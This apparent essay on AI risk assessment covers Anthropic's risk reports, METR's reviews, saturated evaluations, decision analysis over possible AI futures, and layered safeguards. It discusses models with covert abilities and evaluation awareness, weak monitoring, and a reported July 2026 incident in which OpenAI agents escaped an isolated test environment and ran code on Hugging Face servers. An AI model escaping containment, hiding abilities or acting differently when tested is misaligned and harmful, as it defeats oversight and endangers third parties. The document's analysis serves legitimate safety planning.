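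Anthropic itself lists four limitations. The models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, and evaluation awareness may be more common. Either would weaken the evidence from tests across much of the argument. Dangerous abilities or tendencies may also appear suddenly as models get larger. Finally, some misalignment may appear only in particular situations, where it could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

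In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this part in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not remove anything.

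According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic used a new early-warning threshold for automated research: "a doubling of the pace of progress" from the pace before AI began to speed up its research. The new threshold partly addresses METR's objection from the spring, because the pace can double without full automation. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but said it was less confident than before.

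*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

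METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be lower than the level at which the danger begins, so crossing it uses up some of the safety margin. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate of the speed-up, so the public wording was firmer than the evidence allowed.

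### Why these exclusions expire

An argument that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough no longer holds when a more capable model replaces it. Developers are also trying to build many of the abilities being tested. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make an AI product more useful. If a model stays below Google's alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test is also safe in that respect. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic similarly extended its first assessment to future models within a stated scope. Both approaches depend on progress being no faster than the company expected when it set its safety margin.

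Tests also stop being useful for this purpose as models improve, because a test can show a model's limit only if the model fails it. Mythos 5 solved some of METR's 38 tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of the general trend and information from Anthropic.

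Saturation also makes measurements too imprecise to compare with a threshold. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was this wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. With a threshold of 35 hours, nobody could have told whether the model had crossed it.

Evaluators can write harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated measurements, which include much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks still show limits in what models can do, but people have to grade some of them by hand, which restricts the number of trials. If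 METR had graded 20 evaluations, for example, finding none of them useful would still be consistent with a success rate of 14%.

### Evidence that could replace the tests

When evaluators run out of tests, they depend more on what developers tell them. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It ran only a few tests of its own, over ten working days. This kind of evidence is far broader than results from 38 tasks, but outsiders have to trust the company that supplies it.

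Deeper access reduces that dependence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write out before they answer. The companies also shared unpublished information on how they used and monitored AI. Written reasoning can reveal a plan that doesn't appear in the final answer, but it becomes less trustworthy if developers reward models for how the reasoning looks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists "grading pressure" on that reasoning among the topics in Anthropic's August report.

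METR has also suggested measurements that could give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of a company's training methods and its spending on different parts of research. Evaluators could test whether a model helps with other dangerous research by running randomised trials in which some experts use it and others don't. Such trials measure how much a model helps people, so they would not show what it might do on its own.

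Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model's behaviour can't justify a high-stakes release by themselves. They also want evidence about the organisation, as regulators require in aviation and nuclear power. A lapse at Anthropic shows why that evidence needs checking. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. An argument that relied on those classifiers would have been wrong during that time, whatever the model's test scores.

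Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing such arguments. Companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could check, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. A company could at least state which model and tools its argument covers, how many trials it ran, the date the argument expires and, as Barrett and colleagues recommend, which observation would invalidate it sooner.

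## How far exclusions can guide alignment strategy

Company tests cover one model for a few months, but people who plan alignment research or AI policy have to choose strategies that will take years. They would like to rule out some futures so they can stop spending effort on them. Ruling out a future helps only if it changes which strategy is best, and often the best strategy stays the same.

### Five worlds

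*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023) proposes a list of futures to plan for. The list is modeled on the five worlds Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995, which correspond to different answers to P versus NP and related questions about cryptography.

Their list has five outcomes. In one, AI progress soon stalls. In the other four, AI keeps advancing, and civilisation either remains recognisable or gives way to something else, with a good and a bad version of each.

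| World | What happens | What regulation could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI stops improving, or costs too much to use for most jobs | Little that matters |
| Futurama | AI changes life as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly for the better, and remains a tool | Spread power widely, require trials before mass use, defend against misuse |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology brings mass surveillance and job losses and enriches a tiny elite | Prevent this world, through the measures listed for Futurama |
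| Singularia | Superintelligent AI treats people kindly and gives them abundance | Nothing needed |
| Paperclipalypse | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity, on purpose or as a side effect | Nothing, short of a worldwide ban enforced by armies |

Some readers objected that Aaronson and Barak's list sorts worlds by outcome rather than by cause. Two worlds that differ only in one person's decision could fall into different categories, and a planner can't observe the outcome in advance. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, so no theorem or limit on chip production could rule out only one of them. Aaronson and Barak even allow that people might disagree about which of the two a given future is.

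People also disagree about which outcomes are good. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding argues that humans could also cause suffering on an enormous scale, so he rejects the common assumption that a future under human control is good and one under AI control is bad. He cites Brian Tomasik, who sees only a 52% probability that human control would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI.

Sorting by outcome also makes the worlds hard to exclude. In the usual picture of Paperclipalypse, AI improves itself too quickly for people to notice and takes milliseconds to decide to kill everyone. Current estimates of software progress count against an explosion that fast, but Paperclipalypse can't be excluded because AI could also destroy humanity after years of slower progress. Yudkowsky made a similar point about goals in a comment on the post, arguing that an AI system with thousands of desires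 could be just as deadly as one with a single odd goal, such as making paperclips, if human survival wasn't among those desires.

AI-Fizzle has become less plausible since 2023, at least for mathematics. In August 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematical research in the style people have known. Even if progress stopped today, existing systems would have transformed that field. But AI-Fizzle also covers a future in which AI is too expensive or unreliable for most jobs, and proofs of theorems don't rule that out.

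Aaronson and Barak acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that the world could move from one category to another. The list is useful for describing what is at stake, but choosing a strategy requires categories based on causes, such as how fast AI improves, which determines how much time people have to correct mistakes.

### A small decision

Suppose a planner has two strategies. Strategy A fixes problems as they appear, and strategy B prepares early. The numbers below are ratings of each strategy's result in three possible futures, where higher is better.

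| Strategy | Slow progress | Fast progress | Stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix problems as they appear | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: prepare early | 7 | 6 | 3 |

If the planner can rule out fast progress, A is better in both remaining futures (10 to 7 and 5 to 3), so the planner can choose A without knowing how likely each future is.

Ruling out a stall settles nothing. Let p be the probability of slow progress, so that fast progress has probability 1 − p. The expected result is 10p for A and 7p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + p, for B. Strategy A is therefore better only if

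10p > 6 + p

which means that p must be above two thirds. The planner has removed a third of the list and still needs a probability to make the choice.

Ruling out some futures is enough to settle a choice only when one option is better in every future that remains, which decision theorists call dominance. Otherwise, the planner also needs either probabilities or a rule about how much risk to accept.

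One such rule is to pick the strategy whose worst result is least bad. With all three futures on the list, A's worst result is 0 and B's is 3, so the rule picks B. If fast progress is ruled out, A's worst result rises to 5 and the rule picks A. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* cites Sven Ove Hansson's point that, under deep uncertainty, deciding what counts as possible can matter as much as choosing the decision rule.

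The planner doesn't always need to rule out a scenario completely. With these numbers, A has the better expected result whenever the probability of fast progress is below 25%, and B does whenever it is above a third, however the rest is divided between slow progress and a stall. Evidence that lowered the probability from 40% to 20% would therefore change the decision from B to A, even though fast progress would still be entirely possible.

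When the stakes are higher, a scenario must be ruled out with more confidence before a strategy can ignore it. If A led to a catastrophe worth −1,000 under fast progress, instead of 0, it would be the better choice only if the probability of fast progress were below about 0.2% to 0.3%. Suppose the argument against fast progress has a 5% chance of being flawed, and fast progress has a 10% chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The probability of fast progress is then 0.5%, so B is the better choice even though the argument is probably sound.

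Dominance can also mislead when the strategy affects which future arrives. Suppose fast progress is impossible, but fixing problems only as they appear (A) leads to an accident and then a stall, while early preparation (B) keeps progress slow and steady. The planner then gets 5 from A and 7 from B, even though A scores higher than B within each future.

Forecasts can also affect the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If a government announced that fast AI progress was impossible, developers might relax their precautions and investors might move their money, and either response could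 change how AI develops.

### Robust decision-making

Planners face deep uncertainty when they cannot assign reliable probabilities to the results of their options. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends robust decision-making for such cases. Analysts propose several strategies and use a computer to test each one under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for the conditions in which each strategy does badly, then improve it or identify warning signs that should prompt a change of course. They want a strategy that does tolerably well under all the combinations, even if it is not the best under any of them.

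One way to compare strategies is by regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best strategy for that future. In the example, A's largest regret is 6, under fast progress, and B's is 3, under slow progress. Suppose a third strategy starts like A but keeps a team ready to switch to B at the first signs of acceleration. If it scores 9 under slow progress, 4 under fast progress and 4 in a stall, its largest regret is only 2. This advantage depends on getting a warning in time. If the team switched too late and the strategy scored 1 under fast progress, its largest regret would be 5, worse than B's.

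The method can help people agree on a plan without agreeing on a forecast. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the usual approach of predicting and then acting leads to gridlock when people dispute the prediction, or to overconfidence when they accept one that turns out wrong. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes applying robust decision-making to AI with thousands of generated scenarios, instead of preparing extensively for the one to three that seem most likely.

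Planners can compare options by their largest regret without giving exact probabilities, but they still have to judge which scenarios are plausible enough to include. Suppose they add a scenario in which early preparation provokes an arms race, so that B scores −10 and A scores 5. B's largest regret rises to 15, and A becomes the better choice by that measure, even if the arms race is very unlikely. *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* accepts that focusing on extremely unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive and that selecting relevant scenarios takes judgement.

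The results are also only as reliable as the model, and nobody can check a model of superintelligence against a historical record. If a model assumes that AI systems never deceive their testers, running it repeatedly will not show that a strategy is vulnerable to deception.

### Mistakes in reasoning from scenarios

Some errors come from treating scenarios as measurements. Betz describes a study of 162 energy scenarios that found some renewable sources "more likely" than others to play an important role. Counting scenarios can't show this, because the 162 were not a random sample of all possible futures. Likewise, if AI progresses slowly in 900 of 1,000 simulated futures, that does not give slow progress a 90% probability. Betz also warns against taking probabilities from experts without evidence that they are good at answering that kind of question. This warning clearly applies to the expert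 surveys about AGI, in which a change of wording moved the predicted date by decades.

A plan that works in a few extreme scenarios can still fail in the cases between them. German regulators planned the country's electricity grid around four scenarios that were supposed to cover the whole range of probable developments, but Betz points out that a policy acceptable in all four could fail in some other future. Planning around the five worlds of AI carries the same risk, since Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases. A safety plan might work if AI stays weak, and also if it becomes powerful enough to defend every computer network, but fail if AI learns to attack networks before it learns to defend them.

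People can also use a wide range of scenarios to support whatever they already want to do. In 2015 auditors estimated that dismantling Germany's nuclear power stations would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion. The energy companies had reserves of €38.3 billion, and the economics minister concluded that this was enough. An AI company would make the same mistake if it justified its safety budget by assuming the slowest progress anyone still considers possible.

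Another error is to confuse what could happen with what somebody can bring about. Betz notes that the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy may be even, but that nobody can make it so. He criticises the environmental organisation WWF for presenting a technically possible switch to renewable energy as an achievable goal. In alignment, the undecidability theorems don't rule out a capable AI system with a safety proof, but this doesn't show that any developer can build one before competitors release something less safe.

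The list of futures may also omit the one that happens. In science, the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory after eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among the candidates. Stanford argues from history that it often wasn't. Charles Darwin, for instance, suggested that every part of the body sheds particles that pass to the offspring. He did not consider that parents and children might resemble each other because both grow from the same hereditary material.

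When the physicist John Preskill read *Five Worlds of AI*, he asked where the world was "in which we all become cyborgs". Aaronson replied that it probably belonged within Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on how one felt about being a cyborg. Categories this broad can include nearly any surprise, but they give little guidance on what to prepare for. Categories based on particular causes are more useful for preparation, though they are more likely to omit a possible outcome.

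Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives affects some exclusions much more than others. Turing's theorem covers every program, including those nobody has thought of. Limits on chip production apply to every plan that needs more chips, whatever the chips are for. But refuting ten accounts of how AI could cause a disaster doesn't show that AI is safe, because there may be an eleventh that nobody has thought of.

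### Designing without a universal safety checker

No program can correctly judge the safety of every other program, so developers have to choose designs whose safety they can check. A gatekeeper can refuse programs it can't certify. Pérez-Acle shows that, to offer a guarantee, it needs a rule that admits every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The rule may admit or refuse any other program. A hospital, for example, could promise to run any scheduling program written in a restricted language without network access, and make no promise about other programs.

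Gumbau Mezquita argues that every practical way of containing a self-modifying AI system gives up generality, fast checking or an exact guarantee. Developers can choose what to give up based on how the system will be used. A system that controls a power station can do without the freedom to rewrite itself, while a system that drafts letters can probably do without an exact guarantee.

Searching harder for flaws does not replace a proof. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

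Kang and Kim prove that an AI system that searches for attacks, however good it is, cannot turn failed attacks into a proof of safety. One example can prove that a system is vulnerable, but a claim that it is safe covers every case. If the searcher must stop after a set number of attempts, it will wrongly declare infinitely many vulnerable programs safe. A better searcher still makes the world safer, because developers can fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

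Because every safeguard has weaknesses, developers use several at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, in which harm gets through only where the holes line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much this could help. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with a probability of

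0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the probability is still 10%, and nine of the ten safeguards add nothing.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment methods and find that the cheapest share almost all their weaknesses. In one of these, people rate a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. In another, an AI system rates the answers according to written rules. A third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three depend on a supervisor that can judge the model's work, so a sudden jump in the model's ability could make all three fail at once. Dung and Mai think combining two other methods would cover nearly all the weaknesses they studied. The first is debate, in which AI systems expose each other's errors before a human judge. The second is representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of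 concepts such as honesty. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and nobody has yet shown that debate works in the most capable models.

The possibility of a fast intelligence explosion limits how much protection developers can get from adding safeguards. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a sudden jump in capability that defeats every safeguard relying on gradual progress, and that otherwise each safeguard fails independently 10% of the time. The chance that every safeguard fails is about 6% with two safeguards and about 5% with ten. An eleventh that still works nine times out of ten after a jump would reduce it to about 0.5%. Developers who can't rule out a jump should value such a safeguard far more than another one that works only when progress is gradual.

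### Preparing for a fast explosion

In the most explosive current estimate, AI software improves a thousandfold in about 15 weeks. Any preparation that takes longer than that has to start before the explosion does. Governments can't count on passing new laws or training technical inspectors in 15 weeks, but they could call a meeting or order a halt if someone already has the authority. An explosion within a week is very unlikely under these estimates, so a plan can leave some decisions to people who need several days. In this case, planners can use both the futures they can exclude and the ones they can't to decide what to do first.

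In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues suggest matching each response to the evidence it needs. Language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in tests, because a dangerous ability matters before anyone sells it. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs start to disappear, but governments need years to set up the programmes.

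They also recommend deciding in advance which events should prompt a new plan, such as AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. That trigger might come late. The share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, though a different measure, rose so quickly in 2026 that a reassuring figure might become alarming within months. Sarma and colleagues advise against making responses automatic, since AI has already passed many supposedly decisive thresholds without much change in policy.

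Mengesha argues that companies and governments put too much effort into preventing failures and too little into deciding what to do after one. He proposes a public registry of scenarios, such as one in which an AI model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies would each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. They could also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

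Experiments offer some support for sharing plans in this way. In games that imitate climate negotiations, players who don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies contribute too little to avoid it, even when they all want to cooperate. Mengesha expects the same problem in AI, because each company is unsure what the others would do. He concedes that vague plans help companies bargain with regulators and competitors. A registry might therefore need the incentives he suggests, such as easier access to public computing resources for companies that file good plans.

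### Whether to act on futures nobody has excluded

Supporters of early action point out that governments prepare for other events they consider unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on its probability. If AGI arrives late, a government that prepared early still has better experts and tests. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) argues that national security leaders need adaptable plans whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) adds that even a modest advantage in withstanding AI accidents could grow into a decisive competitive one, which is a reason to prepare even if there is no intelligence explosion.

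Critics reply that the mere possibility of a disaster is too weak a basis for policy, because anyone can think of a disaster that nobody has ruled out. Thorstad's objection to tiny probabilities with enormous stakes applies here. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. They also list the harms of acting too early, such as rules that favour large companies over small ones and prevent some research. People easily overlook these harms, since nobody can count the inventions that were never made.

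The possibility of disaster is also often an argument both for and against a policy. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* describes a debate in which one side rejects a policy because it might lead to disaster, and the other replies that the alternative might lead to an equally bad one. For example, strict rules for AI developers might prevent a catastrophe, or they might cause one by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If we know only that both outcomes are possible, the two arguments cancel out. To choose between the policies, we have to show that one disaster is more likely or would do more damage.

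Aaronson and Barak suggest a different reason to set a future aside. They write that if ordinary regulation could do almost nothing to prevent Paperclipalypse, people might want to focus on the other worlds "for methodological reasons alone". This reasoning holds if every available option leads to the same result, because then the possibility of that future can't affect which option to choose. But they mention one option that might make a difference, a worldwide agreement to stop, and alignment research may be another. A planner would have to show that all such options are useless before ignoring Paperclipalypse.

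Vinding questions whether the fastest scenarios deserve priority even if they are possible. He thinks lasting mistakes could also happen under slow growth, and that people may have a better chance of preventing them there. For example, if fast progress has a 20% probability and safety work has a 1% chance of changing the outcome, while slow progress has an 80% probability and the work has a 3% chance, then the work is 12 times as likely to make a difference in the slow future. The stakes under fast progress would have to be more than 12 times as high to justify focusing there. Vinding's own doubts about fast progress rely partly on the claim that the largest training runs had apparently stopped growing after 2018, which later models have refuted. His argument about where safety work does the most good doesn't depend on that claim.

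Much of the dispute disappears when people discuss particular preparations and not preparation in general. Suppose a measure costs c points under slow progress or a stall, and gains 6 points under fast progress. It is worth taking if the probability of fast progress is above

c / (c + 6)

An emergency drill with a downside of half a point is worth holding if the probability of fast progress is at least about 8%. A long pause in AI development, with a downside of 5 points, is worth supporting only if that probability is at least about 45%. Someone who gives fast progress a 20% chance should therefore hold the drill but not support the pause.

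If fast progress threatens human extinction, the gain could be 1,000 points instead of 6, and even the pause would pass at a probability of 0.5%. The critics' objection is strongest here, because people can claim a 0.5% chance for almost any disaster they can describe. A fast intelligence explosion has more evidence than that, since METR has measured faster progress at Anthropic and attributes most of it to AI. This justifies taking the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue or how much harm a pause would prevent.
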